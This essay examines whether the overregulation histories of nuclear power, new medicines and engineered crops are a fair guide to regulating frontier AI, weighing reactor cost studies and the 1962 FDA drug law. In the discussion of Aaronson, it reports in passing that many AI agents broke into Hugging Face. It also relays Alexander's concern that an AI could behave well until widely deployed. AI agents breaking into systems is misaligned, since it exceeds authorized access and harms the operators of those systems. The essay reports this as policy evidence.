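# Do the Lessons of Overregulated Nuclear Power, Medicines and Engineered Crops Apply to Frontier AI?

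## What is the overregulation argument, and how is it applied to AI?

The overregulation argument is a case against strict rules for artificial intelligence, based on the history of nuclear power, new medicines and genetically engineered crops. Its proponents say that public fear of these technologies pushed governments into rules so heavy that society lost more from the rules than it would have lost from the technologies, and that fear of AI is now pushing governments towards the same mistake. US officials make versions of this argument, as do some researchers who take the dangers of AI seriously. Some critics accept the history but reject the conclusion.

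### What the terms mean

*Overregulation* means rules whose total cost, including lost benefits, exceeds the harm they prevent. Strict or expensive rules are not necessarily overregulation. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives housing as an example. Cities review new buildings to prevent environmental, cultural and equity harms, and he argues that these reviews led to homelessness and rents that the middle classes can barely afford. Much of that cost consists of homes that were never built, so measuring it requires estimating what would have happened without the reviews.

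Regulators can err in either direction. A *false approval* lets through something that does more harm than good. The usual example is thalidomide, which several countries allowed to be sold in the late 1950s. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. A *false rejection* blocks or delays something that would have done more good than harm. Alexander's example is the institutional review board, the committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. He argues that fear of a few deaths from unethical studies has led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from delayed medical progress, a figure he takes from a book and does not derive.

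*Approval regulation* prohibits the use of a product until an authority has judged the evidence and given permission. In the United States, for example, a company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Because a product stays prohibited if the authority does nothing, critics of overregulation worry more about approval than about measures such as fines after an accident.

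*Third-party risk* is risk to people who neither use the product nor agreed to the risk. A patient who takes a new pill bears most of the risk herself and can refuse it, while a family living downwind of a reactor has no such choice.

A *reference class* is the group of past cases that a forecaster uses to predict a new one. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a car insurer, which can price a policy because it has a long record of similar accidents. With a new technology, the choice of class often determines the forecast, so comparing AI to vaccines leads to a very different forecast than comparing it to nerve gas.

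*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Mythos in mid-2026. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. The developer cannot recall those parameters once others have downloaded them, whereas it can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that a planned voluntary review of advanced models would leave out cheaper open ones.

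### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion, and different questions test each of them.

1. Fear of a new technology led governments to write strict rules for it. Did regulation stop nuclear power, or did something else?
2. Those rules cost more than they saved. Nuclear power is a test of this too, and so is the question of what approval rules cost in medicines and engineered crops.
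3. People fear AI in the same way, so the earlier technologies are the right reference class for it. Here it matters who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it, whether a chance of global catastrophe changes the arithmetic, and whether the speed of AI development weakens or strengthens the case for strict rules. There is also the question of whether AI is a special case, or whether people say that of every technology they fear.
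4. So strict rules for frontier AI would probably be the same error. This depends on whether regulation could stifle AI at all, given the money behind it, on whether a regulator can stop the release of a model, and on which mistake society could undo, a false approval or a false rejection.

The third premise claims both that people fear AI and that this fear is about as exaggerated as fears of the earlier technologies were. The first claim is easy to show. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump's untenable strategy for AI*, nearly eight in ten Americans want the development of powerful AI slowed or halted. The conclusion also depends on the second claim, which is much harder to show because opinion polls can't establish whether a fear is exaggerated.

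Nuclear power, medicines and engineered crops are also on the list because many people already think governments regulated them too heavily. Cases chosen for their outcome can show that overregulation happens, but they are little evidence of how often it does. Alexander's own list of technologies that went badly includes leaded petrol and the refrigerants known as chlorofluorocarbons, and adding those to the reference class would make the forecast less comforting.

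"Strict rules" can also mean many things. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls for licensing, independent safety evaluation, liability and financial backstops. The overregulation argument applies most directly to bans and licences, which can produce a false rejection. It has much less force against a requirement to report accidents, because reporting blocks nothing, though opponents may fear that a light requirement will grow into a heavy one.

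### Aaronson's version

Scott Aaronson gave one of the clearest statements of the argument from nuclear power in *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist who was then working on safety at OpenAI. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney, had just declared its love to a *New York Times* reporter, and people were writing to Aaronson that such models should not be in public use at all.

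He wrote that activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. In his view, the bureaucracy and higher costs they imposed on reactors instead forced a greater reliance on fossil fuels and so "created the conditions for the climate catastrophe of today". He particularly blames the principle that if a reactor is cheap enough to compete, it is not yet safe enough. Under that principle, regulators treat every saving engineers find as a reason to demand more safety spending, so the price never falls.

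Aaronson asserts this history without giving figures. One reader objected in the comments that most activists of the time must have expected oil to run out soon anyway, and so could not have foreseen the effects of their actions. The objection doesn't settle whether the activists were wrong, but it matters for the lesson, because if careful people could not have foreseen that error, opponents of AI rules today may be no better able to foresee their own.

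Aaronson himself concluded that he should not endorse anyone's detailed scenario for AI, whether it predicts utopia or extinction, because the anti-nuclear activists were so certain and, in his view, so mistaken. He allows that even this judgment of the activists could be reversed, since they would have saved civilisation if warming from fossil fuels turned out to be all that prevents another ice age.

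He also qualifies his opposition to shutting AI down, even "for now". He knew of no deaths from ChatGPT at the time, and concludes that people should hold off until they learn more. That judgement rests on the evidence of early 2023 and is open to revision. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) recounts that by July 2026 a large number of AI agents had broken into the open-source platform Hugging Face. The break-in is relevant new evidence even if it caused no deaths.

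Aaronson also names the largest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls it his "Faust parameter" and says it might be as high as 0.02. He concedes that nothing else is relevant to anyone who thinks AI is likely to wipe out humanity, so the nuclear parallel is not meant to persuade such a person.

Some readers mistook the 0.02 for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. He gave an estimate in a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, which put at around 2% the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal part in human extinction. He gave a similar or perhaps higher probability to its playing such a part in saving humanity. He favoured proceeding "with extreme caution". The first commenter asked how extreme caution differs from the regular kind, which is a fair question, since the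 phrase could cover a good deal of regulation. When an open letter proposed a six-month moratorium on AI scaling, Aaronson wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that he still found too many gaps in the story of how a new model would lead to extinction, but he also wondered whether he was making the greatest mistake of his life.

### The political form

US officials make the argument with fewer doubts. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the fullest official account of the history in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (2025). He said that at the end of 1972 the country had 30 nuclear plants in operation, 55 under construction and more than 80 planned or on order, but that over the past 30 years it had built three commercial reactors and closed ten. He blamed the regulation of the 1970s, which he said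 "became an ever-tightening ratchet". A more exact term is *regulatory ratchet*, the tendency of governments to tighten rules after each scare and seldom loosen them.

Kratsios names AI among the technologies that deserve public research money, and he asks for a "pro-innovation regulatory regime". He leaves the audience to draw the comparison with nuclear power. He returned to the subject in May 2026, saying in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios on the One Year Anniversary* that a combined operating licence for a reactor used to take 48 to 60 months. He discussed AI there mainly as a race with China that will need more electricity.

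Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, made the comparison with medicines explicit when he told the *Financial Times* in July 2026, "There will not be an FDA for AI." PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports his objection that developers would have to hire lawyers before they could release anything, which he called "sand in the gears". Although officials rejected licensing on principle, the government had already done some of what a licensing body does, case by case. Weeks before Krishnan's remarks, it had forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of Mythos and had paused an OpenAI launch. Two weeks after his remarks, PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House was exploring a safety regulator.

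Opponents of AI rules also make arguments that don't depend on comparisons with nuclear power or drugs. The Hindustan Times article lists several, including that existential risks are exaggerated, that existing law is sufficient, and that hasty rules would give China the lead. Each has to be judged on its own evidence, since someone could reject the nuclear parallel completely and still oppose a licensing agency because of China.

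### Four replies

Alexander accepts Aaronson's nuclear history but argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI doesn't belong in the same reference class. A faulty aeroplane or reactor fails in predictable and limited ways, he says, whereas a faulty AI might behave well until millions of copies were running and then cause damage. He considers technology in general an excellent bet, but says a sensible gambler wouldn't stake everything on one. He thinks he and Aaronson barely disagree, because he reads Aaronson as answering people who would ban chatbots for spreading misinformation.

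Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, accepts that steadily tightening regulation made new US reactors uneconomic and probably slowed growth. But other industries carried the economy forward, he argues, even though someone in 1978 who learned that no reactor begun after that year would be finished until 2023 might have expected war or economic collapse. He expects much the same if regulation were to stifle AI. He is arguing partly against Alexander, who has put the chance of ruin within a century at over 50% if AI never arrives.

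Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose strict controls on frontier AI, but their objection is that such controls wrongly treat AI as exceptional. They regard it as a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, with effects that will take decades to spread and that people can keep under control. They argue that requiring licences to build powerful models and banning open-weight models would concentrate power in a few firms and make society less resilient, but they support rules for particular high-stakes uses. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they use past technologies to judge how quickly AI will be adopted, but deny that any useful reference class exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

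Other critics doubt the history. According to Just Security, Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975 because the previous agency had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which many people saw as a disqualifying conflict of interest. On that account, the stricter regime was at least partly an attempt to fix a problem in government, and panic explains less of it. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, defends two foundations of radiation protection against critics: the assumption that even small doses carry some risk, and the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Neither objection applies to medicines or engineered crops, so even if both are right, the overregulation argument loses nuclear power, its most vivid example, but keeps the others.

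## Did regulation stop nuclear power?

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s, as AI Impacts notes. No federal law banned reactors, but utilities stopped ordering them and cancelled many existing orders as plants became slow and expensive to build. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that US plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, that by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200, and that costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt to nearly $11,000. These are *overnight costs*, which exclude interest during construction. The first premise of the overregulation argument depends on how much of the cost increase came from regulation.

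### How the rules raised costs

For decades a US reactor needed both a construction permit and an operating licence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI governance that looks at rules in other industries, notes that even test reactors need both. To get the permit, a utility had to submit a basic safety analysis but not a finished design. It applied for the licence only once it had built the plant, so it spent most of its money before learning whether the regulator would accept the result. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, partly blames this arrangement for the most expensive feature of the system, which was that new requirements applied to plants already under construction.

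Reactor builders faced many new requirements in the 1970s. The number of regulatory guides, in which the government sets out acceptable ways to design and build a reactor, grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders had to strengthen structures against earthquakes and move backup systems apart so that one fire could not disable both. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association with an incentive to blame the regulator, calculated that over the decade these changes roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity and tripled the design engineering.

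Changing a plant's design is cheap on paper, but once the plant is half built, a change can mean cutting a hole in an installed beam, or redesigning the piping because the beam can't take the hole, while other crews wait. Since nobody could fix the scope of the work in advance, utilities signed cost-plus contracts, which pay a builder its expenses plus a margin and so give it little reason to economise. Paperwork slowed each change further. At Diablo Canyon in California, crews found two parts in each other's way thousands of times, and each time they had to document the conflict, send it to an engineer, wait days or weeks for an approved drawing and work elsewhere in the meantime.

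A 1980 survey of craft workers at nuclear sites, which IFP cites, found that they lost 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and waiting for other crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. Changing rules explain much of the redoing, but they explain the largest loss, missing materials and tools, less well.

Delay then raised the cost of plants by adding interest. Suppose a utility borrows the full cost of a plant and spends it evenly over T years at an interest rate r. The finished plant costs its overnight cost (the cost before interest) times (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT). At 4%, interest adds about 11% over five years of construction and 28% over 12 years. At 10%, it adds 30% over five years and 93% over 12 years. Regulators caused some of the delay but did not set interest rates, so the 93% cannot be cleanly divided between regulation and interest rates.

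### The regulatory ratchet

It is easy to document that nuclear safety rules tightened, but at least some of the tightening corrected real mistakes rather than responding to panic. Until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault, reactor designers had not considered earthquakes at all. Later analysis showed that severe earthquakes were possible in far more places than anyone had thought. The history of tornado protection is similar. Experts considered a meltdown extremely unlikely until Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, suffered a partial one in 1979. The safety changes that followed added an estimated 10% to the labour cost of a new plant and 15% to the cost of materials.

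Loosening the rules proved much harder. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once proposed to exempt material from regulation if it would expose no individual to more than 1 millirem of radiation a year. The average American receives about 620. According to IFP, citizens at public meetings called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, five states banned such waste from their landfills, and the commission dropped the proposal.

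A licensing reform in the 1990s also failed to work as intended. The government merged the permits to build and operate a reactor into one, which required a complete design at the start and should have ended design changes during construction. But the first reactor built this way, Westinghouse's AP1000, was very hard to build as designed, and any departure from the approved design needed several further approvals. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval, the NRC also made it redesign the building around the reactor to withstand aircraft strikes. The federal government began another round of reform in 2025.

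Critics often trace the ratchet to the principle that operators must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Officially, ALARA requires operators to reduce exposure until the cost of going further becomes disproportionate. The hosts of a podcast by the magazine Works in Progress argue that in practice "reasonable" came to mean whatever a plant could afford. On their account, the oil crises of the 1970s raised electricity prices, regulators demanded more protection because operators could now pay for it, and the requirements stayed when prices fell. Aaronson blames much the same principle. The hosts also describe a modern British case in which the regulator tightened some of its target risk levels because the industry could now meet them easily, without any new evidence of harm.

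But ALARA can't be the whole explanation. The same hosts say that much of the increase in costs came before it. IFP adds that every country has adopted the principle, as has the US Navy, which has often controlled the cost of its nuclear ships. American power stations must have been unusually expensive because of something that other countries and the Navy did differently.

### What the cost studies found

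To find out how unusual the United States was, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all the reactors ever built. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research centre where two of the three worked, summarises the results in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. The United States was an outlier, while costs rose much less in several other countries and fell continuously in South Korea. The three researchers concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

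In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus attributes cost trends mainly to policies, institutions and perhaps national engineering cultures. This supports the overregulation argument but is a broader claim, because a country's institutions include how it organises its utilities as well as how it regulates them.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, rejected that paper's method and conclusion. They objected that overnight costs leave out interest and so understate the cost of slow construction. They calculated that the French figures put the cost of that country's reactors at €73 billion, when the total was €106 billion with interest and some omitted engineering work. South Korea was the only country in the sample where costs appeared to fall in the modern era, and its figures came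 from its own nuclear utility and had not been independently audited.

Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused several things, including the trend in actual costs and the gap between estimated and final costs. The two sides disagree less on the main point than they seem to. Costs rose almost everywhere from the 1970s, which suggests a shared cause. The much larger rise in the United States suggests an American cause as well. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, likewise finds that costs in seven countries fell rapidly, then began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s, well before Three Mile Island.

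*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) tracked 61 categories of cost for one Westinghouse design between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings on the site, accounted for 72% of the increase in cost, while the reactor itself hardly changed. For three of the four standard designs that US utilities built in large numbers, the first plant was the cheapest.

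The team modelled one structure in more detail: the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to the effect of safety inspectors and other safety staff on construction work, and about 30% to research and development, mainly a redesign that made the steel much thicker. They attributed the remaining 40% or so to builders performing worse, for reasons such as low morale or a poor supply of tools.

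IFP attributes at least 30% of the increase in whole plants' costs between 1976 and 1988 to regulation. But the 30% figure is for the containment alone, whose direct cost was only 3–4% of a plant's total in those years, and 80% of the containment's cost increase came after 1987. Regulation's share of that increase could also be higher than 30%, since the redesign partly served safety and the rules may have damaged morale.

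Another way to isolate the regulator's effect is to compare plants that it regulated at the same time. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) starts from two cost profiles of US reactors that entered service in 1987. The typical plant took 98 months and cost $2.53 billion before interest, while the well-run plant took 72 months and cost $1.46 billion, or 42% less. Cost and construction time therefore depended heavily on who built the plant, even in the worst period for American nuclear construction.

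Their model attributes 47.7% of the gap to rework, 30.1% to low productivity, 18.2% to financing and the rest to supply delays. It attributes 36.1% of the rework to the regulator, or about a sixth of the whole gap. That share is largely an assumption, because they scored the engineers and builders for competence and then blamed the regulator for all the remaining rework. The comparison also can't measure costs that the rules added to both plants.

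### France and South Korea

France built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000, on average 2.6 years faster than US plants and at much lower cost. The government announced the programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate, and a single national utility, EDF, ordered reactors in long identical series. EDF's head recalled that when an engineer proposed an improvement, the company filed it for the next series and told him that "right now, we change nothing". French costs still rose, and by more than the official figures show if Koomey and his co-authors are right. France has since had problems like those in the US. At its new Flamanville plant, new requirements arrived while manufacturers were already making the large components, which delayed the project by years.

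In South Korea one company designs, builds, owns and operates all the reactors. It began by importing proven foreign designs and later developed its own. The audit problem makes its costs hard to trust, but there is some evidence from abroad. A Korean company built the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates for 25% over budget, while the two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia went more than 100% over budget.

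Building cheaply may have lowered quality in South Korea, where a scandal over counterfeit parts in 2013 helped to stall the nuclear programme. American documentation rules exist partly to prevent the use of such parts, and they can make a nuclear-grade component 50 times as expensive as an ordinary industrial one.

Both countries had a government committed to a long nuclear programme and a single buyer that could insist on standard designs. Their record is better evidence for stable rules and central planning than for light regulation.

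### Explanations that do not depend on regulation

Koomey and colleagues emphasise weak demand and growing competition. Utilities had ordered reactors expecting electricity use to keep growing quickly, and when growth became erratic they no longer needed all of them. In the US, 40% of cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. This is good evidence against the view that a single accident and the panic after it killed the industry. It is weaker evidence against the regulatory ratchet, because the commission had also issued most of its new guides before 1979.

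The industry also made promises it couldn't keep. The Works in Progress hosts describe companies that underbid to win contracts and moved to larger, more complicated designs, assuming costs would scale predictably. In Britain, a consortium close to bankruptcy won the contract for Dungeness B by promising to build in four years a type of reactor that nobody had built at full scale. Work began in the 1960s and the plant started up in the 1980s. Management also mattered in the United States, where a government study cited by Forsyth and colleagues found that construction cost 35% less when the utility managed the work itself instead of hiring an outside firm.

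The design of electricity markets can also discourage investment in reactors. Construction accounts for 60–80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so investors must pay most of the cost before earning anything and then need decent prices for decades. A market that pays only for power as it is sold doesn't assure them of those prices, especially when gas is cheap. Some people who want more reactors therefore think guaranteed revenue would now help more than deregulation, although AI companies' demand for power may provide some of that assurance.

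The claim that overregulation killed nuclear power appears mostly as an analogy in arguments about AI. People who work on nuclear policy seldom say regulation was the only cause. Defenders of the claim reply that it is about the past, and can be roughly right even if reviving the industry today would also take new supply chains, steady political support and better markets. This is fair, because repealing a rule that destroyed an industry won't bring back the skilled workers who left. But their reply supports only the weaker claim that regulation played a large part.

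### What was lost

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates what the United States gives up each year. He supposes that under different rules nuclear power could supply another 20% of the country's electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, at $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. That would save $16 billion a year, compared with total electricity sales of about $400 billion. He assumes that coal causes 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, gas 3 and nuclear 0.03, mostly from air pollution. At those rates, replacing coal would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year and replacing gas about 2,000. He values the avoided climate damage at $20–30 billion a year.

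The cost saving is the less certain part of the estimate. The $20 figure relies either on an advocate's estimate of what reactors could cost or on US builders matching South Korean costs, figures that Koomey and his co-authors distrust. Heninger finds almost no direct saving compared with gas. The figure of 20,000 deaths holds only if reactors displace only coal, and by 2022 coal supplied only about 20% of US electricity, so they would have to replace all of it. The figure fits earlier decades better, since coal's share was 45% in 2010. The whole estimate also depends on regulation being the only reason that the reactors don't exist.

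Germany is a clearer case because it closed reactors that were already running, so the dispute over construction costs doesn't arise. AI Impacts cites a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha of what happened when the country shut half of its nuclear plants. Other power stations, some of them burning coal, filled the gap. The closures added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and air pollution caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. The benefits, less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth $0.2 billion.

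Even if the cost of accident risk was ten times the estimate, the closures cost far more than they saved, so they were overregulation by definition. But they were a political decision, which the government made in response to the Fukushima disaster of 2011. They show that fear can lead a rich democracy into an expensive mistake, but not that American licensing rules were a mistake.

### How much of the premise survives

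There is good evidence that US regulation made reactors much more expensive. Even Koomey and colleagues agree that Three Mile Island raised costs through new requirements. But the claim that regulation alone stopped nuclear power does not hold up, and nobody has produced a reliable figure for regulation's share of the cost increase across whole plants and the whole period. It is also unclear how far the rules came from fear. The revolt over the 1-millirem exemption seems to have come from fear, while the earthquake rules seem to have come from engineers learning about a danger. Heninger is unsure whether the commission simply had no incentive to see plants built or whether activists set out to slow them.

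It is even harder to tell whether the rules did more harm than good, because none of these estimates counts the accidents that the rules prevented. As a rough calculation, if regulation accounts for only a quarter of the reactors that were never built, and those reactors would have replaced gas, Heninger's lower figure still implies about 500 deaths a year, or 20,000 over four decades. The rules would have had to prevent at least that much harm to be worthwhile. One severe accident near a large city might conceivably do that much, so overregulation is likely but not certain. The clearest case is changing the rules for plants already under construction. The French programme and the US Navy also put safety first, and both kept their designs fixed while they built.

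## What did approval rules cost in medicines and engineered crops?

Medicines give a cleaner test of approval regulation than reactors do. The United States changed its law on a known date, companies introduced dozens of drugs a year before and after the change, and Britain had a similar industry under a different regulator. There is less evidence on engineered crops, and the best-known estimate of what their rules cost covers only one crop, a rice meant to prevent blindness in children.

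### What the 1962 law added

From 1938 a US company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The agency had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180, and if it did nothing the company could start selling the drug. Companies could also give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no supervision.

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because of prices. He thought companies were patenting minor variants of old drugs and selling them with exaggerated claims. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted without the thalidomide disaster. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the old law, because a medical officer, Frances Kelsey, judged the testing inadequate. The Americans it harmed got it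 through the loophole for investigational drugs. The political scientist David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, counts 2.5 million tablets distributed this way, involving 1,200 doctors and about 20,000 patients, and ten babies born with deformities. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, says the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide and might well have approved it. It quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the 1962 law would not have kept it out.

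The 1962 amendments closed the loophole by requiring companies to submit a plan to the FDA before testing a drug on people, and to get the subjects' consent. They also removed the deadline after which a drug was approved automatically if the FDA had not objected. The largest change, which had little to do with thalidomide, required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that their drugs worked as claimed.

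Modern drug testing has three main phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they usually assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. The company then applies for approval, and FDA staff check the data, the factory and the label, which takes about ten months for a standard application and six for an urgent one. Once the agency approves a drug, doctors can prescribe it with few controls, even for conditions the approval doesn't cover.

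Drug applications grew much longer. Seidman reports that one company, Parke-Davis, submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and 430 for another in 1958. Its application for a contraceptive in 1962 ran to 12,370 pages, and its application for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968 ran to about 72,000.

### New drugs before and after

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had sold before. US companies introduced 41.5 a year on average in 1951–62 and 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To find out whether the number would have fallen anyway, he fitted a simple equation to the years 1948–62:

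n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, X reflects recent prescription sales, P reflects spending on doctors, and N is the number of drugs companies have already introduced. He assumed that companies want a bigger stock of drugs when the market grows, and that each year they close a fraction k of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have. He estimated k at about two-thirds. The equation explained 80% of the variation in new drugs per year, including a fall from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Projected forward, it gave 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies actually introduced. He attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

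The loss from having fewer new drugs depends on whether the missing ones would have worked. Peltzman reasoned that if many drugs launched before 1962 had been ineffective, their sales would have dropped as doctors learned from experience. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories after one year and still had 8.3% after four, at slightly lower relative prices. He concluded that consumers had wasted very little on ineffective new drugs, and that each year's missing drugs cost them $330–400 million in lost benefits, equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. He asked readers to treat these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

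This method works only if doctors can tell which drugs work. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, though most experts thought they should hardly use it. Peltzman had anticipated the problem and checked the judgments of hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association, which suggested that fewer than 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective both before and after the law. But in the FDA's own Drug Efficacy Study, which reviewed products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, the agency had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective by 1984. Peltzman's main estimate leaves out combinations and copies of existing drugs, which outnumbered new chemical entities by about seven to one, and this helps reconcile the two results. The law may have removed many ineffective combinations and copies.

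Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, raised a more basic objection. Peltzman's equation contains only demand for drugs, so his method attributes to the law any change that demand can't explain. They list other things that changed at about the same time. Researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Safety science was improving, so careful companies would have run more tests anyway. Thalidomide had also frightened people. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that companies and doctors would have become more cautious even if the FDA had done nothing.

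Britain can serve as a partial control, since its companies drew on the same science and its doctors had seen thalidomide's effects at first hand. In Peltzman's own rough comparison, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. His equation implied a fall of 66% over the later years. So causes common to both countries seem to explain only a modest part of the American decline. The comparison can't rule out causes specific to the United States, such as a greater fear of malpractice suits. It may also understate the law's effect, because British companies that hoped to sell in America had to meet the American rules too.

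Critics of the FDA also pointed to particular drugs. The Cato Institute records that the agency approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while they kept appearing in Britain. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the two countries drug by drug and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. Econlib, a free-market economics website, overstates the delay when it says that beta blockers, a class of heart drug, reached Europe in 1967 and America only in 1976. Seidman notes that one of them, propranolol, was already on sale in the United States when the Senate held its hearings in 1973. Practolol, one of the beta blockers he mentions as missing from the American market, later damaged patients' eyes, and Britain withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

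Some of the delay had little to do with the law. According to FDA staff who spoke to Seidman, a single official had the power to block heart drugs and thought the market already had enough of them. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. Congress did not repeal anything, but the agency's managers then removed the bottleneck, and by 1974 Wardell was telling Congress that the FDA had improved markedly.

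In a 1985 review, the Cato Institute estimated that developing a drug cost $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times the level of the early 1960s, and that development times had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade. Drugs now commonly take ten years or more to get from laboratory to pharmacy. Econlib puts the cost per approved drug in the 2000s and early 2010s at $2.56 billion in 2013 dollars, including spending on drugs that failed and the returns investors gave up while they waited. It extrapolates from past growth that the cost today is probably at least $8 billion, but nobody has measured it.

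Regulation can't easily explain the whole increase, because the basic legal standard has changed little since 1962 and costs kept rising for decades. The FDA may have applied the same standard more strictly over time, as the nuclear regulator did. But the existing drugs that new ones must compete with have also improved, and proving a small advantage takes a large trial. The failure rate is ambiguous too. Grabowski and colleagues report that about one in three drugs that entered human trials in the 1950s reached the market, and fewer than one in ten by the 1970s. Success would become rarer if stricter tests caught more bad drugs, but also if companies gave up on good ones.

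### Why officials fear one mistake more than the other

Journalists can photograph the people harmed when an official approves a dangerous drug. Delaying a good drug also harms people, but a man who dies of a heart attack doesn't know that a drug still under review would have saved him, and neither does his family. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said the agency could not find one congressional hearing in its history into a failure to approve a drug. He said hearings criticising approvals were so frequent that his staff had not tried to count them.

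Officials who feel the harm of wrong approvals more than the loss from wrong rejections could demand much stronger evidence of safety. Suppose a drug would do as much good if it is safe as harm if it is dangerous. An official who weighed both errors equally would approve it whenever it was more likely to be safe than dangerous. One who felt the full harm of a wrong approval but only a tenth of the loss from a wrong rejection would wait until the chance of danger fell below about 9%. An official could act this way without being lazy or hostile to industry. Seidman quotes an FDA official who said the agency sought outside advice partly to share a responsibility too heavy for it to bear alone.

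Industry pushes the FDA towards approval. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate that drug companies put a thousand times more pressure on the agency than consumer groups did. Patients can push too, once they know what they are missing. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Their disease killed quickly, they knew which drugs they wanted and they were well organised. Few victims of delay meet all three conditions. The bias towards false rejection is therefore probably real for most drugs, but weaker where the patients it harms know what they are missing.

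### What approval buys

The best argument for approval is that neither patients nor doctors can judge a drug by using it. Many patients recover without treatment and others die despite good treatment, so a doctor who sees a few dozen cases learns little. The economist Marc Law argues that market forces may not keep quality up when buyers of any product can't tell, even afterwards, whether a seller has cheated them. Seidman adds that doctors don't pay for the drugs they choose and rely heavily on manufacturers for information. In Latin America, where the rules were looser, the same manufacturers generally made broader claims for their drugs and disclosed less about the hazards.

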